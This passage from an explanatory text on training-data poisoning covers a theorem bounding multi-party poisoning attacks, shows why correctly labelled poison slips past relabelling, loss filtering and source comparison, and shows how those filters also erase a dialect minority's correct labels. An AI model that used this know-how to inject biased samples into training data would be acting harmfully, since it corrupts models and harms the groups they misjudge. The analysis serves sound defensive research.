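Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, proved that some damage is always possible. Suppose an attacker controls k of m contributors and can influence a share p of what each of them submits. Take any bad outcome, such as misclassifying one particular comment, that would happen with probability μ without an attack. Then some attack raises its probability to

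μ^(1 − p × k ÷ m)

A 5% chance rises to 17% if the attacker fully controls four of ten contributors, but only to 5.8% if the attacker controls half of one contributor's data.

The attack uses only correctly labelled examples. In an earlier version of the work, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), the attacker draws genuine examples, estimates what the final model would do after each, and favours those that make the bad outcome more likely. Checking labels cannot stop this theoretical form of biased sample injection.

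The theorem allows contributors to have different distributions, which makes learning harder, as Konstantinov and colleagues point out, so it doesn't contradict the more hopeful result for corrupt sources. The damage also depends on μ, the chance of a bad outcome before the attack. If good training has cut μ to one in a million, the theorem guarantees only that the attacker with four contributors can raise it to about one in 4,000.

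### Correct labels that pass, and correct labels that don't

Nearest-neighbour relabelling does not change the 50 genuine complaints that someone added to the 100 reviews mentioning an ethnic group, because their labels agree with those of similar reviews. A language model would give them the same labels, and their loss is low because the labels fit the text. Loss correction has no effect because the flip rate is zero. Wan and colleagues note that their own correctly labelled poison would still work if the victim relabelled all the data. They tested their loss filter only on wrongly labelled examples.

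Comparing sources might not help either. If one contributor hid the 50 complaints among 950 ordinary reviews, the complaints would change any classifier's error rate on that source by at most five percentage points. With only 1,000 reviews per source, that change may be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

Only a count of the labels for that group would reveal the skew. If a trusted sample shows that half of the reviews mentioning the group should be positive, the company can halve the weight of each of the 100 negative reviews, so that together they count as much as the 50 positive ones. But a real change in customers' opinions would look the same in the counts.

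The same filters can remove correct labels from comments by people who write differently from the majority. Suppose one group uses a word as a greeting and everyone else uses it as an insult, and the data contains 40 friendly comments with the word and 160 hostile ones. All are correctly labelled, but their wording is otherwise too similar for the defence to distinguish them. With nine neighbours drawn from this mixture, a friendly comment has a hostile majority around it 98% of the time, so relabelling would mark nearly all the greetings as toxic.

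The rule from the earlier calculation, which repairs labels when 20% are flipped at random, also erases a 20% minority of correct labels, because both look like a few exceptions among similar examples. Loss filtering has the same problem. A model that gives all these comments an 80% chance of being toxic has a loss of 1.61 on each greeting and 0.22 on each insult, so the filter would remove the greetings first. A language model that performs poorly on the dialect would also mislabel many of the correctly labeled comments.

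Paudice and colleagues expect their method to do little harm because it should relabel a similar share of genuine examples in both classes. That may be true for the data as a whole but not for the greetings, where all the changes go in one direction. Like Wan and colleagues, they measured the harm from their defence by average accuracy, which would barely show the loss. Similarly, most of the pairs that Robust DPO removes could be about dangerous requests. To limit the harm, the company could report how many examples a filter removes or relabels from each group, and ask readers who know the dialect to check those examples before training.
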